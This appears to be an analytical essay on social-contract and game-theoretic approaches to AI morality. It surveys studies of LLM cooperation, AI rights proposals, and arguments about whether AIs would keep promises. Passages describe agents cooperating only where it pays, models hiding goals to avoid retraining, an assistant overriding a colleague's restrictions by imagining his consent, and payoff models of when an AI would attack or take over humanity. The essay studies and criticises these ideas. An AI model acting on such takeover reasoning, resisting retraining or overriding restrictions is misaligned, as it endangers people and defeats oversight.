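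These thresholds depend on the choice of units. Counting one person's gains in cents instead of dollars makes the product a hundred times larger. This doesn't change which arrangement is best, but it makes the effort of thinking count for a hundred times less by comparison. A designer therefore has to fix a common scale for everyone's gains, which gives up one of the main advantages of the Nash product.

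To test the idea, Levine and colleagues wrote 240 short stories about AI agents that could do some good by breaking a rule. In the 120 hard cases, the researchers judged that everyone involved would benefit and would consent if asked. In the 120 easy cases, the harm was large and only the rule-breaker stood to gain. Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered under four different instructions: give only a yes or no, apply the obvious rules, simulate a negotiation, or first decide whether to apply the rules or simulate a negotiation. The last instruction told the models to simulate a negotiation only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

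Applying rules used few words and worked well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Simulating a negotiation was almost always right but used the most words. Letting the model choose a method gave high accuracy with a moderate number of words, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

"Right" here means the model gave the answer the researchers had chosen, which was to break the rule in every hard case. The instructions for the simulated negotiation also told the model to look for the greatest mutual benefit and ignore its other moral ideas, so they nearly told it which answer would count as right. The results show that models can follow these methods and save effort by choosing between them, but they are much weaker evidence that the answers are morally correct.

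In one of the hard cases, an AI research assistant needs a figure for a $1 million grant application. The figure is in a collaborator's restricted folder, but a permissions error lets the assistant open the file. The collaborator, Dr Chen, is out of contact. The researchers say the assistant should open it. Yet Chen hasn't agreed to anything, and nothing in the case establishes that he would share in the money. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, and this objection is more pressing when a machine uses imagined consent to override someone's actual restrictions.

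The instructions also required the models to assume that their answer would set no precedent. This is strange for a system that may run as thousands of copies, all likely to reason alike. Chen might agree to let one assistant read one file and still object to every assistant deciding for itself when he would have said yes.

### Why the machine would keep the rules

A machine with no stake in the agreement has no selfish motive to behave differently when it is being tested. The car in the crash gains nothing from hitting the cyclist, so it has no reason to swerve during tests but brake in a straight line when no one is checking. Its mistakes may be serious, but they should be as likely to appear in testing as anywhere else.

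This holds only if the rules don't conflict with any of the machine's other goals. The research assistant is supposed to help its director win the grant, and it also decides what the imaginary Dr Chen would say. If developers reward it for finished tasks, they will also reward simulations in which the absent party consents. The assistant could then break rules regularly while sincerely reporting that everyone would have agreed.

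Leben doesn't claim that the theory supplies a motive to be moral. On this account, someone who can exploit others without risk does wrong by exploiting them, but has no practical reason to care. Leben compares morality to a chess opening, which remains a sound strategy whether or not a particular player wants to use it. For robots, Leben proposes to "hardwire a genuine concern for ethics" from the start.

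Leben's design for a driverless car shows how hard it is to decide how strong that concern should be. The car's destination attracts it, possible collisions repel it in proportion to the harm they would do to the worst-off person, and the car follows the combined force. If the destination attracts it strongly enough, the car will take a path that its moral rule counts against. Leben accepts this, on the grounds that immoral conduct benefits the agent in rare cases. A designer could instead give avoiding harm absolute priority, but every journey carries some risk to somebody, so the car would never drive anywhere.

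The threat of losing future cooperation doesn't deter a machine that gains nothing from cooperating. Its designers have to instil moral concern directly, and they can't tell from inspecting the trained network whether they have succeeded.

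## What agents learn when trained in social dilemmas

Designers can try to instil moral concern in agents by placing them in social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, and rewarding certain choices. Such training often changes what an agent does, but it is harder to tell what the agent has learned. Until training ends, an agent that has learned to cooperate can behave identically to one that has learned to cooperate only when doing so is rewarded.

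### Moral codes found by optimisation

Hutchins's three-part essay on morality as cooperation contains an ambitious plan for this kind of training. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* starts from five premises:

1. Several intelligent agents interact and can negotiate with one another.
2. They have different goals, and each generally acts selfishly to reach its own.
3. Each can cooperate, for instance by trading, or defect, for instance by stealing, with payoffs roughly like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.
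4. Cooperation brings benefits that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power and protection from harm.
5. Each agent can follow a moral code, a set of rules that limits what it may do in pursuit of its goals.

Agents with quite different goals can follow the same code of conduct, because a code rules out certain acts without setting the agent's whole strategy. For example, the rule "send no false figures" forbids a purchasing agent one kind of act but lets it decide what to order and when.

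Hutchins's agents judge a rule in three steps. An agent notices that an act was good or bad for itself, generalises from the act to a rule, and asks whether the rule would help or hinder others in pursuing their goals if everybody followed it. The last step comes from Immanuel Kant, but Hutchins lets the parties negotiate the result, which Kant would not have allowed. Since thought experiments are unreliable and clever agents find loopholes, Hutchins would also test moral codes in a simulated world. Every member of a group starts with the same code, written in a formal language that lets software detect each breach. The agents use reinforcement learning to get as much as they can for themselves under the code, while an evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies the codes whose groups do best. Hutchins has no results yet, but wants to study how codes slowly change to close the loopholes that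 agents look for.

Hutchins expects the search to arrive at familiar rules against violence, theft and lying, because human morality supposedly developed in a similar way. This idea draws on the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who argues that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. He predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgments about these behaviours. They found 962, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of dominance.

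This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperating, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers looked only for judgments about the seven behaviours, not for unrelated moral rules. Two of the seven, courage and loyalty to one's group, can also help a group attack its neighbours.

Hutchins considers a population splitting into groups perhaps the most important way cooperation can fail, and optimising codes could encourage such splits. Suppose each firm has eight dealings a week with members of its own group and two with outsiders who trust it. With the purchasing agents' payoffs, a code of honesty towards everyone earns the firm 10 × 3 = 30. A code that allows lies to outsiders earns it 8 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 34, so the algorithm will keep that code. If the outsiders find out and start lying too, the same code earns only 8 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 26, less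 than honesty towards everyone. The algorithm therefore favours honesty towards outsiders only if they can retaliate.

Hutchins most fears a division between AI systems and humans, because AI systems can exchange information with each other much faster than with people and share few of people's concerns. Hutchins would like agents to define the group as broadly as possible, but admits to having no argument from first principles for this. AI agents can already cooperate to do wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of them had cooperated in an attack on another company.

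### Simple learners with moral rewards

Most actual experiments are much simpler than Hutchins's plan. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired up agents that each kept a small table of estimates of how much reward an action would bring, given what both players had done in the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every pairing 100 times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 1. The agents differed only in their rewards:

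| Agent | Reward in each round |
| --- | --- |
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 if the payoffs are equal, and less the further apart they are |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | An equal blend of equality and kindness |

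By the end of training, selfish agents always defected, while the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated. Cooperating worked well when these agents played each other, but against a selfish agent they scored 1 and the selfish agent scored 4 in every run.

The selfish agents never learned to cooperate with each other, although the earlier arithmetic of repeated games shows that they could have sustained cooperation. They gave the next round a weight of 0.9, and at these payoffs a grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile at any weight from (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5 upwards. But early in training both moved mostly at random, and defecting against a partner whose moves don't depend on one's own brings 1 more in every round. Both had therefore learned to defect by the time they were playing deliberately.

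Selfish learning could also hurt the learner. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent gets 5 for cooperating with a cooperator and only 4 for defecting against one, yet in up to 43% of runs it ended up defecting while its partner cooperated.

The moral rewards also have odd features. Cooperating with a defector raises the total payoff from 4 to 5, so a utilitarian agent has no reason to stop, even though it receives only 1 of the 5. The equality agent gets the maximum reward when both players defect, because their payoffs are then equal. Two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of the runs, though Tennant and colleagues found that longer training slowly moved such agents towards cooperation. The deontological agent gets 0 whatever it does after its partner has defected, so its reward gives it no reason to keep cooperating with a selfish agent. It probably does so because of the way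 the program breaks ties.

The kindness agent shows most clearly how a reward can miss its target. It earns 5 for cooperating, whatever happens to its partner, so it would still cooperate in a game where doing so hurt the partner. In simulations from 2022, Jakob Stenseke tried to model character more closely. His agents had adjustable dispositions that stood for virtues, and they learned from experience in a tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by overusing a resource that all of them need. They learned to handle problems of cooperation, but their reward came from a conception of the good life that the designer supplied. These simulations show what agents do once somebody gives them a moral goal, so they provide little evidence about how self-interest could lead agents to adopt one.

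*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) placed language-model agents with psychological drives in a simulated world where they had to survive. At first they fought without restraint. Later they made social contracts and accepted an absolute ruler, and peace followed, much as Hobbes had described. But language models are trained on many texts about Hobbes and kings, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar story. The agents in Tennant and colleagues' simulations were not trained on text, and the selfish ones never learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

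### Cooperating, or cooperating where it pays

Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent in long series of exchanges with partners that punish lies, and it becomes reliably honest. It may have learned to be honest, or to be honest where that pays. Watching more exchanges of the same kind won't settle the matter, but changing the game can:

| Change to the game | An agent that learned to cooperate | An agent that learned to cooperate where it pays |
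| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent knows that this is the last round | Cooperates | Defects |
| Partners can no longer punish | Cooperates | Defects |
| Both players do better if both defect | Cooperates, and both lose by it | Defects |

A decent agent would fit neither column. It would cooperate even in the last round and without the threat of punishment, but it would also recognize when the action called "defect" had become better for everyone. An experiment therefore needs one game where cooperation no longer benefits the agent and another where it no longer benefits anyone.

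In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small language model, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some versions received their own payoff as the reward, some received the sum of both players' payoffs, and some received a penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Training with a moral reward could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. When the researchers tested the models on four other games, some of the moral strategies carried over.

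In one of these games, both players do better if both defect. The utilitarian model was rewarded in training for the players' total payoff, so if it had learned to raise that total, it would have defected. Instead it cooperated, which made both players worse off. It had learned to cooperate, a cruder lesson than the one its designers intended.

In another check, the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions, and the selfish model then looked moral. It seems to have learned to prefer a particular label, which meant defection during training but cooperation after the swap. Testing it only with the swapped labels would therefore have been misleading.

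Wording also affects models that have had no such training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the description of the Prisoner's Dilemma one feature at a time. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", even if the payoffs were rescaled or the task was described neutrally. Renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" replaced this steady cooperation with an erratic mixture of choices in all four models. Experimenters who use the traditional names may therefore be measuring a model's bias toward the word "cooperate".

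A designer might do better to train the reasoning as well as the choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on worked examples from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Each example contains a step-by-step calculation and the action that it favours. One set of examples follows a purely selfish agent. The other follows *homo moralis*, an idea from economics that resembles Hutchins's test of universal rules. Such an agent chooses the action *x* that maximises

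(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*),

where π is its own payoff, *y* is what it expects its partner to do, and κ is the weight it gives to asking what would happen if both did the same.

With the purchasing agents' payoffs, honesty towards an honest partner is worth 3 and lying is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so the agent is honest once κ reaches 1/2. Towards a liar, honesty is worth 3κ and lying is worth 1, so κ only has to reach 1/3. The partner's payoff does not appear in the formula, so κ does not measure concern for others. An agent with a high κ would stop cooperating in a game where joint defection pays both players more, so such a game is a useful check on whether a model applies the formula or has only learned the answers.

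### How language models play

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma much like a grim trigger: once the other player had defected, it never cooperated again. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later models vary so much that its behaviour is a poor guide to theirs.

Much of the newer work uses the public goods game, which extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players. If four players share a pot that doubles, each unit contributed brings the group 2 units but returns only 0.5 to the player who gave it, so a selfish player contributes nothing and still receives a share of what the others put in.

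Two papers from 2025 reported that models which reason at length before answering often free-rode. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20%. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents could pay to reward or punish each other. The o1 models still struggled to cooperate, while some models without extended reasoning kept contributions high. Better reasoning doesn't by itself determine whose payoffs an agent counts, so the reasoning models probably worked out what a selfish player should do and then did it.

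Because these games are abstract, a model might reasonably treat them as puzzles to win. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game in realistic settings where the profitable choice was unethical. No model behaved morally throughout. Their behavior varied with the type of game, the moral setting, the other player's actions, and whether the agent's own survival was at risk.

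In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) made a much larger comparison, of 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive games and in games that only require coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano is a small, cheap model, so this isn't a comparison of each company's best. But Affonso also found that cooperation shifts unpredictably from one version of a model to the next, and that ability test scores don't predict how much a model cooperates.

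The last rounds are more informative than the averages. In games with a known end, the newest Google models cooperated until nobody could punish them any more, and then all defected, as one would expect from agents that have learned to cooperate when it benefits them. The earlier rounds alone would not have shown this. Anthropic's most capable models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, where a purely selfish player never would. This might reflect some regard for the partner, but it might equally be a habit of choosing the option that sounds nicer. Experiments with neutral names for the options would be needed to tell which.

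Morally irrelevant details can also change how agents behave. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) ran ten-round public goods games with three models and prompts in different languages. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60% in every condition but collapsed faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese. The paper suggests that the models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in that language. Whatever the cause, a model firmly committed to dealing fairly would do so equally in every language.

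### Training for the group

If a selfish reward teaches selfish play, rewarding the group might seem the obvious remedy. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose training used a collective reward, and its developers tested a smaller version at several stages on games that the training had not included. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. Without punishment, the result depended heavily on when the researchers looked:

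| Training step | Average contribution without punishment |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | about 50% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 186–200 | 50–53% |

A developer who tested only with punishment would have seen steady cooperation at every stage. One who stopped at step 100 would have thought the collective reward was working, but by step 200 contributions were no higher than at step 50.

The model's written reasoning suggests caution more than greed. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 onwards, while openly self-interested language did not become more common. An agent that fears others will not contribute needs reassurance, while an agent that wants to exploit them presents a different problem. But written reasoning is not a reliable record of why a model acts, and in a single round both kinds of agent keep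 their money.

Better company may provide some of that reassurance. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a few agents to cooperate and put them in a public goods game with unmodified ones. The unmodified agents contributed more as the number of cooperative agents grew:

| Cooperative agents added | Contribution by the unmodified agents |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 69.5 |
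| 3 | 71.8 |
| 4 | 73.4 |

The first cooperative agent made the largest difference (7.3) and the fourth a small one (1.6). The cooperative agents had been fine-tuned in a setting closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they had carried their behaviour over to a new kind of game. The unmodified agents' response is harder to interpret. They may have become more willing to help, or they may have found contributing less risky with reliable partners. If agents adapt to their partners this readily, a few selfish ones could presumably make a group less cooperative.

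*Pedagogical Games* reports the widest transfer. Researchers fine-tuned a language model only on numerical games, with explicit moral rewards but no moral language, and the model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games were neither too simple nor too complex for the model.

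A preference for a word like "cooperate" can't explain this, because the new settings used a different vocabulary. Group size may explain the contrast between the two kinds of game. In a two-player game, an agent can do well by tracking what its partner will do in return. This is harder in a larger group, which may push a model towards a more general disposition to avoid harm, though that is only a guess. The 35% figure is also the best result, not the typical one. It would help to know which harmful actions remained, because if they were mostly ones that benefited the model, it could have learned to behave well only when doing so was in its interest.

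Ordinary public goods games cannot test for the danger that worries Hutchins most, because everyone affected is a player. A designer could test for it by adding a bystander. Suppose four agents have 10 units each, and whatever they contribute to a pot is doubled and split equally among them. If all of them contribute everything, each ends with 20 units and the group gains 40. But if each unit contributed also takes 2 from the bystander, the bystander loses 80, twice what the group gains. An agent that has learned to help its group will still contribute, and its partners may punish it if it doesn't, while an agent that has learned to care about everyone its actions affect will keep its units.

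## A contract between humans and AI systems of unequal power

Since designers can't easily tell whether training has made an agent care about others, some writers propose making an actual agreement with AI systems instead. Each machine would have rights of its own and something to lose if the agreement failed. This proposal is the closest to Hobbes, and it shares his assumption that each party can hurt the other.

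### Whether a machine could be a party

According to *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020), a machine needs four abilities for "something like social-contract reasoning": planning ahead, assessing benefits and harms to itself and others, making commitments, and regulating its conduct to fit them. People could then negotiate terms with it that both sides would hold themselves to. None of this requires emotions. Companies, universities and governments have no single consciousness, yet they pursue their own aims, sign contracts and keep most of them. This precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because a company is made up of people whom a court can fine or imprison.

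In an interview, Devolder (2022) asked the same philosopher, Peter Railton, whether such machines would have moral duties. He replied that if duty involves guilt, a machine without consciousness has no duties. But a borrower who must repay by a certain date or pay a penalty has an obligation whatever anybody feels, and a machine could have that kind of obligation too. People would also have obligations to machines. In his view, someone who borrows from an AI trader and doesn't repay treats it unfairly, because it lent the money expecting repayment.

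Railton also told Devolder that concern "does not have to mean caring with a warm heart". It can mean giving some weight to another agent's utility function, a numerical measure of how well outcomes meet its goals. Automated fishing boats that value only their own catch will deplete the fish stocks, but they can learn to fish sustainably if they also give some weight to the other boats' catch.

A machine that acts only to avoid a penalty can behave like one that gives weight to others, until the penalty disappears. A boat that gives enough weight to the others' losses will leave the fish alone even if nobody is watching, while a boat that gives them no weight will do so only if it expects a large enough fine. If the first boat treats the others' catch as an end in itself, it has genuine moral motivation in the sense used so far, though it feels nothing. The second boat only performs morality,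 but a contract by itself requires no more than that.

### Rights that change the game

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players. The systems they have in mind want things that people don't, reason strategically, and are strong enough to have a chance of winning a fight but not certain to win it. People attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI. The AI attacks by permanently depriving people of power. Under present law, the payoffs might be as follows, with the AI's first:

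| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has little more to lose.

One possible remedy is a legal right not to be deleted or given new goals. People could still make the AI work for them, but the right would limit how badly they could treat it. With this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 in the model instead of 0, and the people who exploit it get 3,500. The arrangement is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 from a war, and people would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone. But one odd consequence is that if people became kinder and let the AI pursue its own goals, it could get 5,000 by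 attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. Let *t* be the amount that the right transfers to the AI. It must exceed 1,000, or the AI will prefer war. People keep 5,000 − *t*, which must exceed 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone. Any *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions. But suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no value of *t* works, because it would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999. Salib and Goldstein add that people would be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

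They prefer giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, because trade can benefit both sides. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without courts, the parties to a sale face the same payoffs as the purchasing agents, so neither keeps the deal. Suppose courts make a party that breaks the deal pay damages and legal costs. If only one party breaks it, each then ends up with 2, instead of 5 for the one that broke it and 0 for the other. Keeping the deal is now better whatever the other party does (3 against 2 if the other keeps it, 2 against 1 if the other breaks it).

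No court could enforce a promise not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Peace has to come from the value of the trade. Each side gains 3 from each deal and at most 5,000 from an attack, so 1,667 peaceful deals earn it more than an attack would.

That calculation gives later deals the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals required, but it can also mean that no number is enough. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the whole series is worth only 3,000. Whether 0.9994 is realistic depends on how often the parties trade. At that threshold, the future loses about 20% of its weight each year if they make a deal every day, but less than 1% if they make one every month.

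The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned. An actual attacker could keep its earlier gains, so only the prospect of future trade can deter it. An AI that has made 10,000 deals with people but expects to need them for only 1,000 more would compare the 3,000 it could still earn from trade with the 5,000 it could gain by attacking.

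Even very valuable trade doesn't make peace the better choice in every case. If the other side attacks, a player that keeps trading gets 0 and one that fights back gets 1,000, so mutual attack remains stable. The new game is a stag hunt. Suppose steady trade is worth V to each side, and the AI thinks people will trade peacefully with probability *p*. Trading is worth *p*V and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better when

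*p* > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

At V = 5,001, just past the point where Salib and Goldstein expect cooperation to prevail, the AI has to be 99.9% confident that people will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50% at 6,000 and about 17% at 10,000. The rights are still an improvement on a game in which attacking is always best, but they work well only if trade is worth far more than what can be gained by attacking.

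Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade has this effect. Salib and Goldstein report that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other with machines.

### The Synthetic Social Contract

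Sekatskaya would give AI systems more than the right to trade. She argues that forcing an AI to comply works only if the AI values its own survival and its designers always have an advantage over it in information and force. She expects them to lose that advantage, partly because an AI that faces retraining has a reason to hide goals its designers dislike. She cites experiments in which models seem to have done so. She doesn't think examining the network's internal states would settle whether an AI is hiding its goals, because an AI that expects the examination has a reason to disguise those states too.

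This reasoning applies to an AI whose goals already conflict with its designers'. If training has given it the goals they wanted, it has no reason to deceive them. Sekatskaya doubts that training can do this reliably, partly because people don't agree on which values to instil. That is a good reason to plan for training to fail, but it doesn't mean that control inevitably leads to deception.

Her alternative, the Synthetic Social Contract, would grant two basic rights. The right to continuity would make deleting a digital agent a crime. Property rights would let the agent own its network's weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, any more than they could take away a person's right over their own body. In return, AI systems would pay taxes, be legally accountable for their conduct and contribute to science and the economy. People would extend the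 rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted.

She leaves to later debate which systems would qualify and how to count an agent that can copy itself. If every copy counts as an agent, a system that makes a thousand copies overnight creates a thousand owners, each with a claim to computers that nobody may switch off. The right to continuity may also be too weak, since it is close to the one that Salib and Goldstein found too fragile to keep the peace in their model. Property helps, because an AI that owns something can trade.

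A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might accept these rights and then use its freedom to prepare a takeover. Sekatskaya gives several reasons why it would stay loyal. The first is that an AI that has absorbed human values may regard them as part of itself and refuse to delete them, much as people would refuse a pill that stopped them caring about babies. But an AI with these values would treat people well without a contract, and the contract was supposed to work even if the AI lacked those values. She argues more convincingly that an AI that has learned to value freedom is less likely to keep its makers' other values if they deny it freedom.

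She also expects many AI systems, built by different developers in different countries, to police one another because none would want to be ruled by the strongest. She thinks they would depend on people to run power grids, chip supply chains and courts. Railton suggests that humans are worth more "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", since agents that share what they know learn faster. That gives an AI a reason to want partners, but they could be other AI systems. Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all the physical work. Dependence on people is therefore a temporary reason for loyalty, and an AI that found this dependence inconvenient could try to end it sooner.

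Her last reason is that war is risky and the AI could have peace instead. Attacking people could disrupt the factories and power supply the AI relies on, and simulating a replacement for human society would take a lot of resources and be unreliable. How much this deters an AI depends on how much it still needs people and how hard they could fight back.

### When one side no longer needs the other

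A small change to the payoffs shows how such a contract can end. Suppose an AI gains a certain amount each year from trading with people. It could instead take over the land, energy and computers that people control and gain 4 a year from those, but it would first have to fight, which would mean a one-off loss. If each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, a steady yearly gain is worth ten times the yearly amount.

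| Yearly gain from trade | Cost of fighting | Value of peace | Value of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Unequal power alone doesn't end the contract. In the second row, people have become easy to defeat, but the AI still needs them. In the third row, it hardly needs them, but they can still do it a lot of damage. The AI gains from a takeover only in the last row, where it doesn't need people and they can't do it much damage.

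Patience makes peace harder to keep here, though it usually helps cooperation in repeated games. The losses from fighting come only once, while the gains from a takeover continue every year. If each year counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, peace in the third row is worth 100 and a takeover 350, so the threat of a fight is no longer enough to keep the peace.

People in the last row could try to buy peace. If they paid the AI another 2 a year, peace would be worth 30 to it, the same as a takeover. If the cost of fighting then fell to zero, they would have to pay 3 instead. So rather than start a war, the stronger side might keep renegotiating the contract until the weaker side had very little left.

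Salib and Goldstein expect trade to stay worthwhile for a long time, even if AI systems become better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an AI can complete 1,000 designs or 10 inspections, and a person can complete one design or one inspection. The AI gives up 100 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI gives the person, say, 20 designs in exchange for an inspection.

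This shows that trade can continue, but a takeover could still benefit the AI more. The AI can gain at most 99 designs from that hour of the person's work. It would gain more by taking the land and electricity that support the person if those resources could run machines producing 200 designs an hour.

David Hume considered a similar imbalance in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that people would not "lie under any restraint of justice" towards them, and the creatures could own nothing. He thought animals were in this position. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to see the peoples of the Americas in the same way, and to abandon even humanity towards them.

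Hume imagined creatures that can reason and resent how they are treated, and lack only the power to resist. A superintelligent AI could put people in the same position. People might then be worse off than Hume's creatures, because he expected human sympathy to make people treat the creatures gently, and an AI may not have that sympathy.

By the same reasoning, today's AI systems have no claim on people. An owner can use a chatbot's work without its consent and switch it off without resistance, so self-interest gives the owner no reason to offer it terms. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights likewise applies only once a system is strong enough to be dangerous. They see this as an advantage because people can observe what a system does but not whether it is conscious, and they argue that the rights would also benefit any conscious system. That may be true of a system that can use a contract,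 but one that could suffer and not bargain would get nothing.

Farm animals are already in that position. Salib and Goldstein mention factory farming as evidence that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when doing so means giving something up. It is also evidence of how a much stronger party treats creatures that can neither offer something in exchange nor resist.

Infants can't bargain either, but contractarians can partly explain why they would be protected. Parents care about their children and will demand protection for them, and most children grow up to be useful partners. This doesn't cover an orphan with a severe lifelong disability, and Gauthier accepted that such people, like animals, fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Other AI systems might protect people from a superintelligent AI as parents protect children, but those systems would have to care about people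 already. Contractualism would protect people however weak they were, but only from an AI that already cared about justifying its actions to them.

### Promises to a weaker party

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a deal with an AI that people can still shut down. People would let the AI become superintelligent, and in exchange it would promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should refuse, because the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it was superintelligent.

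An AI might keep its promises to humans out of honour, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely. They argue that people dislike breaking promises because a good reputation helped their ancestors, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than one limited to cases where reputation mattered. They doubt that training would give an AI the same general distaste. Even people often break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side, as Europeans did when they broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

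The AI might also be able to bind itself, but people couldn't check that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer can't tell which, so buying makes sense only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A dealer who notices the buyer's ignorance will bring out the broken cars, so the buyer can't rely on the average quality of used cars. An AI could likewise keep its word only with those able to detect a lie. In Gauthier's terms, people would be translucent to the AI, but not the reverse.

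The argument about verification is stronger than the one about honour. Evolution had to produce honour from scratch, but a language model learns from the writing of people who already have it, and Anthropic's most capable models often cooperated even in the last round of Affonso's games. But nobody knows whether such habits would survive in a much more capable system, and people who hand over power need to know. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AI systems may keep their deals, so their objection applies once enforcement becomes impossible and does little to weaken the case for small contracts that a court can enforce.

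Both Sekatskaya and Railton answer that there will be many AI systems. Railton told Devolder that other systems would not want a single one to dominate them, and could help people resist it as an alert population resists a dictator. This is a good reason to expect opposition to one AI seizing everything, but a weaker reason to expect AI systems to defend people's share. If three equally strong systems divided human resources worth 12, each would gain 4 and none would dominate the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent systems could verify one another's commitments, which would let them make agreements that people couldn't join. An AI might still defend people if it feared becoming the next weak party, but that fear would protect people only if the systems couldn't agree on a rule that protects them but not humans.

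Institutions are a better answer as long as they are stronger than the parties. A small supplier can hold a huge company to a contract because the state stands behind the court. An AI that is far more capable than any one person, but couldn't defeat a state, would be in the company's position. Law also helps people act together, since police and judges generally enforce it and expect one another to do so. But Salib and Goldstein concede that no party can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. If AI systems came to run the courts and police, people would have to rely on those systems to enforce their own promises.

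The remaining option is to extend trust gradually. Small steps limit the damage from an early betrayal and expose systems that are impatient or bad at hiding their aims, but they reveal much less about a patient system. Suppose half of all systems are loyal and half are waiting for a chance to take over. If both kinds would keep their first hundred small agreements, a system that has kept all hundred is still only 50% likely to be loyal. Its record also may not apply to a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a successor to an adult who doesn't feel bound by a promise made at the age of four. Gradual trust is safest when people can take back what they have granted, but the rights to continuity and property that Sekatskaya proposes are meant to be irrevocable.

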